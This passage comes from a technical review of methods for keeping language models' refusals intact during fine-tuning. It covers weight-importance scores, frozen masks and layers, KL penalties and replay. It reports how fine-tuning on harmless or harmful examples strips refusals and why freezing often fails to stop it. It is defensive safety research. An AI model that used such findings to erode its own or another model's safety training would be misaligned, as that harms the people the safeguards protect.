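| Exact, 500 examples | The same, on a random subset | 84.57 (0.72) | 668 |
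| Sampled | Gradient for one answer drawn from the network's probabilities | 83.77 (0.72) | 817 |
| Empirical | Gradient for the correct answer | 83.28 (0.77) | 817 |
| Batched | Combined gradient of 128 examples | 83.38 (0.66) | 667 |
| No penalty | Nothing | 69.53 (1.34) | 627 |

Even the lowest-scoring version kept about 89% of the exact version's benefit. Van de Ven considers the exact versions substantially better, but the 1.6-point gap between the exact and empirical versions is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs are independent. On a simpler test with digits, all five versions scored about 99%, compared with 85% with no penalty.

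The best penalty strength differed far more between versions than the best accuracy did. On the digits, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Much of this difference could come from gradients cancelling out, because training software usually averages them over a batch. If 128 independent gradients average out to around zero, the square of their average is typically about 1/128 of the average of their squares. Every score shrinks by a similar factor, so λ has to grow to compensate. Van de Ven therefore warns against copying a penalty strength from another paper.

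This does not affect a mask, because dividing every score by 128 leaves the ranking unchanged. But batching also makes the scores noisier, which can change the ranking. Each task has about 10,000 images, or 78 batches. If the batch averages follow a bell curve around zero, each score would vary by about 16% from one random set of batches to another. That could move many weights across the mask's cut-off, yet EWC did as well with the batched score as with the empirical one.

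For a language model, the exact version is impractical because each token has more than 100,000 possible values, each with its own gradient. Scoring refusals that the model wrote itself is closest to the sampled version. Van de Ven's results suggest that a developer with limited computing time should use fewer examples before making other approximations. But those results come from a small image classifier, and 500 examples may be too few for a stable 1% mask.

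A network might also forget less if every weight had the same penalty, so none of these comparisons shows whether the differences between weights matter. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) compares equal penalties with the Fisher score and with the squared-gradient average that Adam has already computed during training. In three sets of image tasks, Adam's average did slightly better than the Fisher score, and both did much better than equal penalties. The scores therefore contain useful information about individual weights, though a crude version captures most of it.

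### When confidence makes a score too low

The results are much worse when the network has to choose among all the classes it has learned, instead of only those in the current task. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trained an image classifier on 50 classes, then added another 50 in five steps. The table gives its final accuracy on all 100 classes.

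| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-Subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher (EWC) | 14.6 | 11.4 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 19.3 | 9.2 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 35.4 | 21.1 |
| Corrected Fisher | 50.2 | 66.2 |

Liu and Chang attribute the problem to the network's confidence. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of p, the gradient contains the factor p − 1, and the Fisher score contains its square. At p = 0.9 the squared factor is 0.01, and at p = 0.999 it is 0.000001. A thoroughly learned answer therefore contributes almost nothing to the score. Memory Aware Synapses avoids this but gives high scores to weights associated with answers the network has already ruled out. Liu and Chang's correction reverses the sign of the network's raw outputs while computing the score, so that confident correct answers produce large gradients.

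Part of the gap may come from the choice of λ. If every score is too small by the same factor, a larger λ fully compensates. Liu and Chang used a software library whose version of EWC, according to van de Ven, computes the batched score, which needs an especially large λ. But changing λ can't correct the balance between examples, because λ multiplies all their contributions equally.

A small share of the training examples can contribute most of the Fisher score. Wiest trained a small network to sort 512 points into two classes after giving 5% of them the wrong label. The mislabelled points contributed 78% of the total score. When he divided each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the network's output, their share fell to 5%.

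A few unusual examples could dominate a refusal score in the same way. If a model is nearly certain to refuse most prompts in a calibration set but less certain about a few, the Fisher score mainly reflects those few. The gradient-times-weight score should be less affected because it does not square the gradient. In Wiest's example, the squared output gradients of the mislabelled points were about 81 times as large as those of the others, so the gradients were about 9 times as large. Without squaring, the mislabelled 5% would account for roughly a third of the total.

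It is unclear how much a correction would help a language model. Wiest's correction raised accuracy by 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1) on a sequence of image tasks, but it did about as well as ordinary EWC when Qwen2.5-3B learned three language tasks in sequence.

### A mask that changes during fine-tuning

A weight's score can also become inaccurate when other weights change. Suppose a network multiplies its input by weight a and then by weight b. The gradient for a is proportional to b. If fine-tuning halves b, the gradient for a halves and the Fisher score for a falls to a quarter, even if a is frozen. Wiest lists this as a limitation of both EWC and his own method, since both compute their scores only once and the scores don't reflect later changes.

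In *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to measure importance drift and correct for it. They fine-tuned language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on maths, coding, logic, general instructions and dialogue, mostly one task after another. Throughout training, they kept a running average of each weight's squared gradient, rescaled the averages within each layer, and froze the 1% of weights with the highest scores. They updated the mask of frozen weights every 500 steps, freezing some weights and releasing others.

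In LLaMA-3-8B, the mask moved steadily away from the first one.

| Progress through training | IoU with the initial mask | Share of the initial mask retained |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.783 | 88% |
| 50% | 0.621 | 77% |
| 75% | 0.514 | 68% |
| 100% | 0.447 | 62% |

Because all the masks have the same size, an IoU of 0.447 means that about 62% of the initially protected weights remained protected and 38% were replaced. This does not support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that training replaced more than half of them.

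Some of the change could be noise, because each mask is computed from a limited number of recent batches. But noise should affect a mask at 25% of training about as much as one at the end, and the earlier mask had lost only 12% of its weights, so most of the later change must have another cause.

Weights also entered or left the mask at a higher average rate in the last eight layers (41%) than in the first eight (12%).

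Updating the mask improved results modestly. Lin and colleagues converted performance on the five tasks to a common scale from 0 to 10.

| Mask | LLaMA-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 7.68 | 8.21 |
| Static, with scores rescaled within layers | 7.82 | 8.36 |
| Evolving, without rescaling | 7.83 | 8.35 |
| Evolving, with rescaling | 7.98 | 8.57 |

Rescaling the scores within each layer helped about as much as updating the mask. On LLaMA-3-8B, each added roughly 0.15 points, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 across three runs. A developer who computes the mask only once could therefore still get about half of the total improvement by rescaling the scores, which changes how they compare between layers.

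The effect on forgetting was smaller. LLaMA-3-8B lost an average of 7.4% of its performance on earlier tasks when trained in stages with similar tasks grouped together. A static mask reduced the loss to 5.1%, and the evolving mask to 4.7%. The static mask came from separate trial runs on each task, so the two masks may have differed in how the weights were scored, as well as when.

Freezing more weights with the static mask lowered the average score. At 5%, it was 7.12, compared with 7.32 for training every weight on a mixture of all the tasks. Tan and colleagues froze 70% of the rows and still improved general ability, but they chose which weights to freeze by the opposite rule. They train the weights with the highest importance scores for the new task, while the evolving mask freezes the weights with the highest importance scores for the task in progress. Freezing even a small share of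 those could slow learning considerably.

Both studies report less forgetting despite these opposite rules. One possible explanation is that any limit on updates reduces forgetting to some extent, as Sun and colleagues found with random masks. Lin and colleagues did not test a random 1% mask.

### Does importance for refusal drift?

The drift that Lin and colleagues measured mainly reflects the sequence of tasks. At each step, the running average keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the new squared gradient. After 500 steps, the earlier gradients have a combined weight of 0.99^500, or less than 1%. A mask computed 500 steps after training moves from maths to coding therefore contains almost no direct information about maths.

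The differences between tasks are large enough to account for the drift. Lin and colleagues compared the top 1% of weights for maths, coding and logic, and found IoUs between 0.28 and 0.42. Two tasks therefore shared 44% to 59% of their top weights, less than the 62% that the first and last masks shared. Lin and colleagues also observed that the mask changed distinctly right after each switch between tasks. The weights' importance for maths could have stayed constant while the mask changed.

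They do offer some evidence that the running score still reflects old tasks. At three stages of training, they made small random changes to a sample of weights and measured the effect on the loss for an old task. The correlation between this effect and the current score stayed between 0.72 and 0.75. This suggests that many weights matter for both old and new tasks, but the two measures could still disagree about which weights matter most. If both were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.73 would mean that only about 30% of the weights in the top 1% on one measure were also in the top 1% on the other.

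A researcher could measure drift for refusal by saving copies of the model at several points during fine-tuning and computing importance scores for each copy from the same set of recorded refusals. A second set from the same source would show how much the masks differ through sampling alone. No published study seems to have done this.

Even that experiment would need careful interpretation, because the scores depend on the model's confidence. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of a refusal's first word from 0.999 to 0.5, the squared factor (p − 1)² for that word rises from 0.000001 to 0.25, a 250,000-fold increase. Requests that contributed almost nothing to the original ranking could then dominate the new one, even if the weights behind their refusals are the same as before. Dividing out the size of each example's output gradient, as Wiest does, would help to separate changes in confidence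 from changes in which weights matter.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the location of refusal is fairly stable. To test their repair method, Yi and colleagues identified damaged safety neurons in a model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, then restored the neurons in the same positions in a model fine-tuned to classify news. The news model's harmfulness score fell to 19.2%, and it still classified 87.8% of articles correctly. The two kinds of fine-tuning therefore probably damaged some of the same neurons.

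Behrouzi and colleagues also reuse positions across models. They select safety neurons in the original model. To restore refusals in versions that other people have fine-tuned, they train the neurons in the same positions. This works only if those positions remain useful after fine-tuning. They don't have to be the most important ones, because training can give a neuron a larger role in refusal than it had before.

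## What happens to safety when the top-ranked weights are frozen

Researchers who froze the weights, neurons or layers that ranked highest for refusal have reached opposite conclusions about whether this preserves refusal. Two of the studies used the same model and the same collection of harmful requests but trained the model very differently, and that difference probably matters more than any instability in the rankings.

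### Two results on Llama 2

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions, while freezing the weights that ranked highest for refusal. They then gave the model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted a response as compliance if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, froze whole neurons and input channels instead of single weights. They scored each unit by multiplying how much its activity varied between examples by the squared size of its outgoing weights, once on refusals and once on harmless instructions. About 1.3% of the units mattered mainly for refusals, and about 71% mattered for both refusals and harmless instructions. They froze the 1.3% together with either another 6% of units from the shared group (about 7.5% in all) or the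 whole shared group (about 72% in all). They then trained the remaining units on all 52,000 Alpaca examples or on Dolly, another instruction dataset.

The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that the model complied with after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, this share was at or near zero in both studies.

| Training data | Nothing frozen | 7.5% to 10% frozen | 48% frozen | 67% to 72% frozen |
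|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Alpaca examples (Wei and colleagues) | 53% | 52% | 34% | 23% |
| 50 Alpaca examples (Wei and colleagues) | 91% | 92% | 91% | 85% |
| 100 Alpaca examples (Wei and colleagues) | 94% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| All of Alpaca (Li and Kim) | 5.3% | 3.0% | – | 2.1% |
| All of Dolly (Li and Kim) | 11.9% | 3.7% | – | 2.9% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that freezing the top-ranked weights protects safety against only minor changes to the model. Li and Kim conclude that freezing preserves safety, and present their finding as an advance on the earlier result.

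The studies differ most in the first column, where nothing was frozen. Fine-tuning on 50 Alpaca examples made the model comply with 91% of the requests in one study, while fine-tuning on all of Alpaca led to only 5.3% compliance in the other. More data did far less damage, so the runs must have differed in something else, such as the learning rate or the number of passes over the data. The model in the first study may have overfit the 50 examples by seeing them many times. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that overfitting to narrow data can make a model forget its safety training even when the data is harmless.

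Under mild training, large freezes reduced compliance by fairly similar relative amounts across the studies. Freezing about 70% reduced it by 57% after 10 examples in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, and by 60% and 76% in those by Li and Kim. The studies disagree about small freezes. Freezing about a tenth of the weights did almost nothing, even after only 10 examples, but freezing 7.5% of the units reduced compliance by 44% and 69%.

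The result for 7.5% is hard to interpret, however, because Li and Kim report training for one epoch (a full pass over the data) with the large freeze before switching to the small one. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the large freeze. Some of the differences are also small. On AdvBench after fine-tuning on Alpaca, the drop from 5.3% to 3.0% is less than the median gap of 5 points that Cao and colleagues found between runs that differed only in their random seed. The drop was larger on HEx-PHI, another collection of harmful requests, where GPT-4 gave its highest harmfulness rating to 16.1% of responses with nothing frozen, 7.2% with the small freeze and 4.5% with the large one. Freezing gave better results in every comparison in the study.

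Freezing helped less with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although Li and Kim also froze the first 12 of its 32 layers to save computation. After training on Dolly, the model complied with 61% of AdvBench requests with no safety units frozen, 51% with the small freeze and 41% with the large one.

Li and Kim compared their method with LoRA and two other techniques that train small added components, all of which led to more harmful responses than ordinary fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that the benefit comes from freezing the right units and not merely from changing less of the model. Freezing an equal number of random units would have tested this more directly, but they did not try it. The three techniques are a poor substitute for that test because they add new weights to the network and ran at different learning rates (0.0001 for LoRA and 0.01 for the other two).

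Li and Kim justify freezing by arguing that fine-tuning takes over units that used to serve refusal. When they scored the units again after training on Dolly, more than 65% of those that had mattered mainly for refusal had moved to another category. This is some evidence of importance drift for refusal itself, but more than half of these units moved to the shared category, so they still mattered for refusal. A unit's category also depends on the difference between two scores, so small errors can change it, and Li and Kim did not use a second set of refusals to measure that noise.

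### Training only the lowest-ranked tenth

The best evidence that a ranking can protect refusal comes from Qi and colleagues, whose method, Safety Preserving Adaptation, freezes 90% of the weights and trains the 10% with the lowest Expected Safety Impact scores. They trained three chat models to classify news articles, answer medical questions or solve maths problems. The table gives the attack success rate (%) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HarmBench.

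| Weights trained | News | Medical questions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Random 10% | 25.4 | 24.1 | 26.1 |
| 10% chosen by RSN-Tune | 23.9 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| Lowest-ranked 10% | 15.8 | 16.1 | 15.6 |

Training random weights raised the attack success rate by 9 to 11 points, while training the lowest-ranked weights raised it by about 1 point. Both models learned the new tasks about equally well, so the protection did not come from preventing learning. Accuracy on maths, for example, rose from 71.1% to 77.8% with the random weights and to 78.0% with the lowest-ranked ones. Qi and colleagues computed the scores on AdvBench and tested on other collections, so the protection carried over to new requests. Results for the two Qwen models were similar.

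The random weights came from the whole model, so part of the advantage could come from the choice of layers and matrices rather than individual weights. The comparison also has no run with every weight trained, so it is unclear how much damage the tasks do without freezing. The damage may be modest, since in the runs by Cao and colleagues, maths and medical data did far less damage than general instructions, the kind of data used by both Wei and colleagues and Li and Kim.

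RSN-Tune, a 2025 method, uses the same kind of neuron score as SafeNeuron. In the version Qi and colleagues describe, it trains safety-related neurons that matter little for general ability and freezes everything else, which is nearly the opposite of freezing the safety neurons. Training those neurons on maths damaged refusal slightly less than training random weights did, although the 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. If refusal depended especially on those neurons, training them should have done more damage than training random weights.

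### Freezing whole layers

SPPFT, proposed alongside SafeLayer in 2025, freezes the layers that SafeLayer finds. Lee and colleagues describe it as largely preserving refusals when the training data consisted of ordinary instructions or contained a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

To test the idea with harmful training data, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models with LoRA on 5 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, with three seeds per setting. To choose which layers to freeze, they copied the original model's internal state at one layer, for every token, into a model that had lost its refusals. They looked for the earliest layer at which this restored at least half of the refusals that copying could restore. Then they froze every layer up to that point in a fresh copy of the original model and repeated the training.

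Freezing did not preserve refusals in any of the six models when they were trained on 100 harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests before training and at most 1% afterwards, even with 18 of its 32 layers frozen. Lee and colleagues also froze the layers published with SPPFT for four other models. After training, those models refused 0% to 19% of the requests, which was not clearly better than with the same number of layers frozen elsewhere.

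Freezing helped when there were fewer harmful examples. In the Llama model, refusals survived training on 10 harmful examples but had collapsed by 25. Across the four models compared at small numbers of harmful examples, freezing the chosen layers preserved more refusals on average than freezing other layers. When 5% of a mixed set of 100 examples was harmful, the frozen Llama model still refused 74% to 92% of requests and learned its new task. When 15% was harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%.

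Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmless data and single weights. In both studies, freezing made a difference after about 10 examples and little or none after 50 or 100. Freezing seems to slow the removal of refusals rather than prevent it.

### Differences between the experiments

The table compares the four sets of experiments.

| Study | What was frozen | Training data | Training settings | Main safety test | Control |
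|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Top 10% to 67% of single weights | 10 to 100 harmless instructions | Learning rate and steps not stated | Refusal phrases | None |
| Li and Kim | 7.5% or 72% of neurons and channels | All of Alpaca or Dolly | Learning rate not stated; twice as many epochs when freezing | Refusal phrases and judge models | No random units |
| Qi and colleagues | 90% of single weights | 2,000 to 4,000 news, medical or maths examples | Learning rate 0.00002; 1,000 steps | GPT-4o as judge | Equal number of random weights |
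| Lee and colleagues | All layers up to a measured depth | 5 to 100 harmful examples | LoRA; three seeds | Refusal phrases and a judge model | Equal number of other layers |

Li and Kim doubled the number of epochs so that the frozen models would reach a training loss at least as low as the unfrozen models'. This answers the objection that the frozen models stayed safe because they had learned less. Extra training would normally make a model less safe, so it probably doesn't explain the benefit they found from freezing.

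They attribute their success to freezing whole neurons. Wei and colleagues' procedure selects weights within each row, so even their largest freeze left about 30% of the weights in every row trainable, and fine-tuning could still change every neuron's output. A neuron whose incoming weights are all frozen responds to a given input exactly as before. This is a plausible advantage, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to test it. A fair test would freeze the same number of weights in two models, as whole neurons in one and as weights selected within each row in the other, and train both on the same data with the same settings. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage is limited, since they froze every neuron in more than half the layers of a Llama model and it still lost its refusals.

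The same model can look protected or unprotected depending on the safety test. Lee and colleagues found almost no refusal phrases in the models' answers after training on 100 harmful examples, whether or not they froze the chosen layers. But a judge model, Llama-Guard, rated fewer answers as unsafe when those layers were frozen. For OLMo-2-13B, the unsafe share was 89% to 95% without freezing, 23% to 63% with the chosen layers frozen and 89% to 96% with other layers frozen. Across the six models, the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase but counted as safe rose from 7% to 30% with freezing. About two thirds of these answers included an explicit legal or ethical warning.

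Wei and colleagues checked only for refusal phrases, so they would have missed an improvement of this kind. Qi and colleagues counted only complete compliance and would not have detected a model starting to give partial help.

### How much an unstable ranking can explain

If different harmful prompts produce different masks, freezing the top-ranked weights could fail because it protects the wrong ones. Li and colleagues' results can be used to check whether this explains the failure Wei and colleagues reported, because both teams studied Llama-2-7B-chat.

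The ten 1% regions that Li and colleagues found with gradient-times-weight scores had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.29, so together they contained at most 2.8% of the weights. A developer who did not know which region was right could freeze all ten and leave more than 97% of the model trainable. But Wei and colleagues froze 48% of the weights, at least 17 times as many as the ten regions contained, and after 50 training examples the model complied with 91% of harmful requests, the same rate as with nothing frozen.

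This argument fails if the frozen 48% of weights missed much of the other regions. No one has checked whether they did, and Wei and colleagues do not state which score they used to choose the frozen weights. But they are unlikely to have missed much if the score was similar. The overlap between Li and colleagues' regions suggests a correlation of at least 0.95 between the scores from two prompt sets, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. At that correlation, more than 99% of the weights in the top 1% of one ranking are also in the top 10% of the other. Even at a correlation of 0.5, more than 90% of them would be in the top half.

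In their smallest freeze, Wei and colleagues froze 9.6% of the weights, which probably included almost all of the ten regions. Yet after only 10 training examples, compliance was 52%, compared with 53% when they froze nothing. An unstable ranking cannot be the main cause of these failures unless the frozen set missed far more of the other regions than this estimate suggests.

A calculation shows why even a perfectly stable ranking might not have helped. Suppose the gradients of the refusal loss follow a bell curve across the weights, and fine-tuning moves every trainable weight by the same small amount, up or down at random. The typical change in the refusal loss is then proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared gradients of the trainable weights. The table gives this change as a percentage of the change with no weights frozen. The middle column is for a ranking based on gradients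 whose correlation with the gradients that determine this change is 0.95, for example because they come from different prompts.

| Weights frozen | Perfect ranking | Ranking with a correlation of 0.95 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 34% | 71% |
| 70% | 12% | 21% | 55% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% | 32% |

Freezing the top 1% of weights prevents almost none of the possible damage to safety, however good the ranking is, because the other 99% together still have most of the influence. Ranking errors make little difference when so few weights are frozen. They matter much more when 90% are frozen, because changes to a few sensitive weights in the trainable 10% can then cause most of the remaining damage. Unstable rankings are therefore a greater problem for Qi and colleagues' method than for a small mask, even though their method gets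 better results.

The table also suggests why freezing half the weights might help after 10 examples but not after 50. If the trainable weights can do only 27% to 34% as much damage per step, they need to move about three or four times as far to do the same damage, and longer training can move them that far.

The real percentages could be quite different. If a few weights have very large gradients, freezing the weights in a small mask would achieve more than the table suggests. If the ranking uses gradient times weight, it can leave small weights with large gradients trainable, and freezing would achieve less. Fine-tuning also follows the gradient of the new task rather than moving weights at random.

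A direct test would be to fine-tune the same model after freezing one region, all ten regions, or an equal number of random weights from the same matrices. If instability were the main problem, freezing all ten regions should protect refusals much better than freezing one.

### How unfrozen weights can change refusal

Fine-tuning can remove a behaviour without changing the weights that used to produce it. Suppose a neuron promotes refusal, and its frozen weights contribute 1.0 to its input on a harmful request. If training changes the neuron's other input weights so that they contribute −1.0, the total is zero and the neuron stays inactive. Training can also change later layers so that the neuron's output no longer affects them.

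Freezing may force the model to learn the new task with weights that would otherwise have changed less. Wei and colleagues found that the top 5% of weights for refusal and the top 5% for harmless instructions overlap heavily in some layers, especially in the attention matrices, so freezing the refusal weights can also freeze weights the new task would use. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original safety mechanism, but they did not test this.

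Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they first let training change every layer. Copying the original model's state at layer 15 then restored refusals, even though the later layers kept their changes. When the researchers froze layers 0 to 17 and trained again, they had to copy the state at layer 27 or 28 to restore refusals.

Part of this shift is unavoidable because the frozen layers are identical in both models. Copying their state has no effect, so any recovery has to come after layer 17. But training in the second run could change only the later layers and still removed refusals, although the first run's changes to those layers could not do so on their own.

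*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* reaches a related conclusion by studying directions, which are patterns of change across many weights, instead of individual weights. The researchers subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the directions that accounted for most of the difference. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. As a control, they did the same with random directions.

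The safety directions and the random ones captured about the same share of each update. The harmful updates were therefore not concentrated where safety training had changed the model most, and blocking those directions would have left most of the update in place. Changes along the safety directions had somewhat larger effects, but on maths ability as well as harmfulness. In one comparison on Llama-3.2-1B, the difference was small. The average harmfulness rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 with the safety directions and about 3.55 with random ones.

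In another experiment, the researchers mixed harmful examples into the maths data and removed the part of the update along the safety directions. This reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced maths accuracy faster. They also compared the updates from harmful, useful and safety training. The harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair and were sometimes the least similar, which suggests that harmful training does more than reverse the changes safety training made.

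These experiments show that many different changes to the weights can cause harm. They do not test freezing directly, because each direction involves many weights. A mask that selects individual weights could still separate refusal from other abilities, even though directions cannot.

Repairing a model after fine-tuning avoids part of this problem, because the other weights have no chance to adapt to the repair. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on film reviews, 5% of which they had replaced with harmful examples, then put safer values into selected positions in its LoRA matrices. The share of harmful responses fell from 56.6% to 46.1% when they chose the positions at random, 31.4% with Wanda, 30.1% with gradient-times-weight and 20.4% with their own ranking. The choice of positions mattered here, although Wanda and gradient-times-weight, which are quite different scores, worked about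 equally well.

This is not a clean comparison with freezing, because the replacement values came from a model that Yi and colleagues had made safer than the original. In a separate test on news classification, 29.9% of responses were harmful after repair with that safer model, compared with 44.4% without the extra safety step. A fairer comparison would be to freeze a set of weights in one run, then leave them unfrozen in an otherwise identical run and restore their original values afterward. If restoring the weights worked much better than freezing them, the likely reason would be that the unfrozen weights had adapted.

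Li, Zhang and colleagues found possible backup neurons, which suggests that alternative routes can also support refusal. Such compensation is often called self-repair. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually switched off a model's safety neurons while training it to keep refusing, so that refusal came to rely on other parts of the network. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train the model to keep refusing, so any new routes it creates are more likely to serve the new task than to preserve refusal.

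## Ways to protect behaviour that depend less on one ranking

Combining several rankings can make a mask less sensitive to the choice of prompts, but fine-tuning the unfrozen weights can still change refusal. Other methods address this by constraining the model's answers, or by deciding before training which weights a behaviour will use. Researchers have tested many of these methods but have rarely compared them with a frozen mask.

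### Combining masks from several calibration sets

A developer with several masks can freeze their intersection (the weights in every mask) or their union (the weights in at least one). Suppose there is one mask each from prompts about fraud, drugs and violence. A weight that matters only for refusing requests about drugs will probably be only in the drugs mask, so the union includes it and the intersection leaves it out.

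Li and colleagues used gradient-times-weight scores to find ten regions in Llama-2-7B-chat, each containing 1% of the model's weights. The intersection of these regions contains 0.3% to 0.8% of the weights, and their union contains 1.1% to 2.8%. By the bell-curve calculation in the previous section, freezing the top 2.8% would still leave about 90% of the possible damage per step, compared with 98% for the top 0.3%.

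The intersection and the union also depend on how many masks the developer computes. With 20 masks from independent samples of the same prompts, a weight with a 95% chance of being in each mask has only a 36% chance of being in all 20. A weight with a 5% chance of being in each mask has a 64% chance of being in at least one. As the number of masks grows, the intersection loses more of the weights that are usually selected, and the union gains more that are selected only by chance.

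Stability selection, a method from statistics, avoids both problems by keeping only the items selected in most resamples. With a threshold of 14 out of 20 masks, it would almost always keep the first weight and almost never the second. A weight with a 50% chance of appearing in each mask would pass about 6% of the time.

Like adding more examples, stability selection reduces sampling noise but doesn't correct a biased score or a biased set of prompts. A developer could run it separately for each kind of harm and freeze everything selected in any of the runs, but no one seems to have tested this. *NeuronFuzz* (2026), a tool for testing model safety, uses stability selection to discard unreliable safety neurons, but it only reads neuron activity and doesn't freeze anything.

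Averaging the scores instead can backfire. In *GPrune-LLM*, Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ranked feed-forward neurons for pruning. The median rank correlation was 0.98 when they redrew the calibration text from the same corpus and 0.62 when they switched between Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. After the switch, some neurons kept nearly the same rank, while others changed rank considerably. The table shows the results of using both corpora to remove half of LLaMA-2-7B.

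| Use of the two corpora | Perplexity on newspaper text | Average accuracy on seven commonsense tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 154 | 45.7% |
| Average of the two scores | 116 | 42.2% |
| Average of the two ranks | 145 | 42.8% |
| Pooled text | 114 | 42.0% |
| GPrune-LLM | 130 | 47.2% |

All three simple combinations made the model better at predicting newspaper text and worse at the commonsense tests. GPrune-LLM instead groups neurons with similar weights and similar shifts in rank, and compares neurons only within their group. If a group has low scores and unsteady ranks, the method uses scores from whichever corpus gives that group more consistent ranks across random subsets. It then learns how many neurons to keep in each group.

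Most of GPrune-LLM's benefit comes from the last step, learning how many neurons to keep in each group. With a different starting score, the full method raised accuracy from 41.5% to 46.4%. The last step alone raised it to 44.9%, using arbitrary groups of equal size. Grouping neurons by how steady their ranks were added 0.3 points, and changing the source of the unreliable scores added another 1.2. The whole procedure took two to three hours on one GPU.

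Xu and colleagues got much better results by mixing general text, commonsense questions, code and maths. After SparseGPT removed 60% of the weights, Llama-3.1-8B kept 52.3% of its coding score with this mixture, compared with 0.4% with web text alone. The mixture covered the abilities they tested, whereas newspaper text probably adds little information about commonsense questions. For refusal, this suggests adding prompts about new kinds of harm rather than more prompts of the same kind. However, both studies deleted parts of a model, and neither measured refusals.

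### Freezing combinations of weights

Suppose harmful requests always give two weights in the same row of a weight matrix the same input, x. Together, the weights contribute x × (w₁ + w₂) to the row's output. Freezing the sum w₁ + w₂ keeps this contribution constant, and fine-tuning on the new task can still change the difference between the weights. Freezing only w₁ doesn't keep it constant, because w₂ can still change.

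*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) proposes WSR-Tune, a method that freezes combinations of weights. It records the inputs to each weight matrix W while the model processes harmful prompts and refusals, then finds the main directions of those inputs. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, W × U expresses the original weights as coefficients along them. WSR-Tune freezes the coefficients with the largest gradients on the refusal data and trains the rest.

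The table shows the attack success rate against a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on a new task, averaged over plain harmful requests and three ways of disguising them.

| Frozen | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% |
| 10% of ordinary weights | 34.0% |
| 30% of ordinary weights | 21.4% |
| 50% of ordinary weights | 18.4% |
| 10% of coefficients (WSR-Tune) | 14.7% |

Freezing a tenth of WSR-Tune's coefficients protected the model better than freezing half of its ordinary weights. The comparison has no random control, so it doesn't show how much of the protection in either case comes from the ranking. WSR-Tune takes both its directions and its scores from refusal data, so a different set of prompts could change which coefficients it freezes. If fine-tuning changes earlier layers, the inputs to later layers may no longer lie along the same directions.

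### Constraining the answers

Freezing does nothing about the original problem that the new task's loss doesn't penalise damage to refusal. A developer can add that penalty directly:

total loss = new-task loss + λ × difference from the original model's answers

Many methods measure the difference between the original and fine-tuned models with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p × log(p / q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the original model's probability and q is the fine-tuned model's. If the probability of starting a refusal falls from 0.9 in the original model to 0.5 in the fine-tuned one, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. The calculation uses no ranking of weights, so the penalty applies whichever weights cause the change.

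The KL penalty can also block learning if it is computed on the wrong prompts. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed it on the new training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful code or advice, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The penalty cut such answers by just over 90% on each of four datasets. But when they trained the model on arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped, it got at most 1% of the answers right with the penalty and 30% to 38% without it. The penalty did not prevent the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese.

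Mixing ordinary examples into the fine-tuning data avoided this trade-off. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% more data, choosing examples that the original model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. This cut harmful answers by 94% on average, and the model still learned the swapped arithmetic. The method required about 5% more training, plus scoring the candidate examples once. They excluded refusals from the added data because refusals made answers to general questions less coherent, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would preserve refusals.

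A more targeted way to protect refusals is Dark Experience Replay (DER), which stores the original model's raw outputs on harmful prompts and penalises the squared difference between these and the fine-tuned model's outputs. The model remains free to change its answers to other prompts. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared DER with other continual learning methods on three tasks and three families of models. DER gave the best balance of safety and new skills, ahead of EWC, which penalises changes to important weights. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also found EWC weak on Llama-3.1, where the attack success rate was 40.2% with EWC and 44.2% without it. Leaving out the training examples with the largest gradients worked much better.

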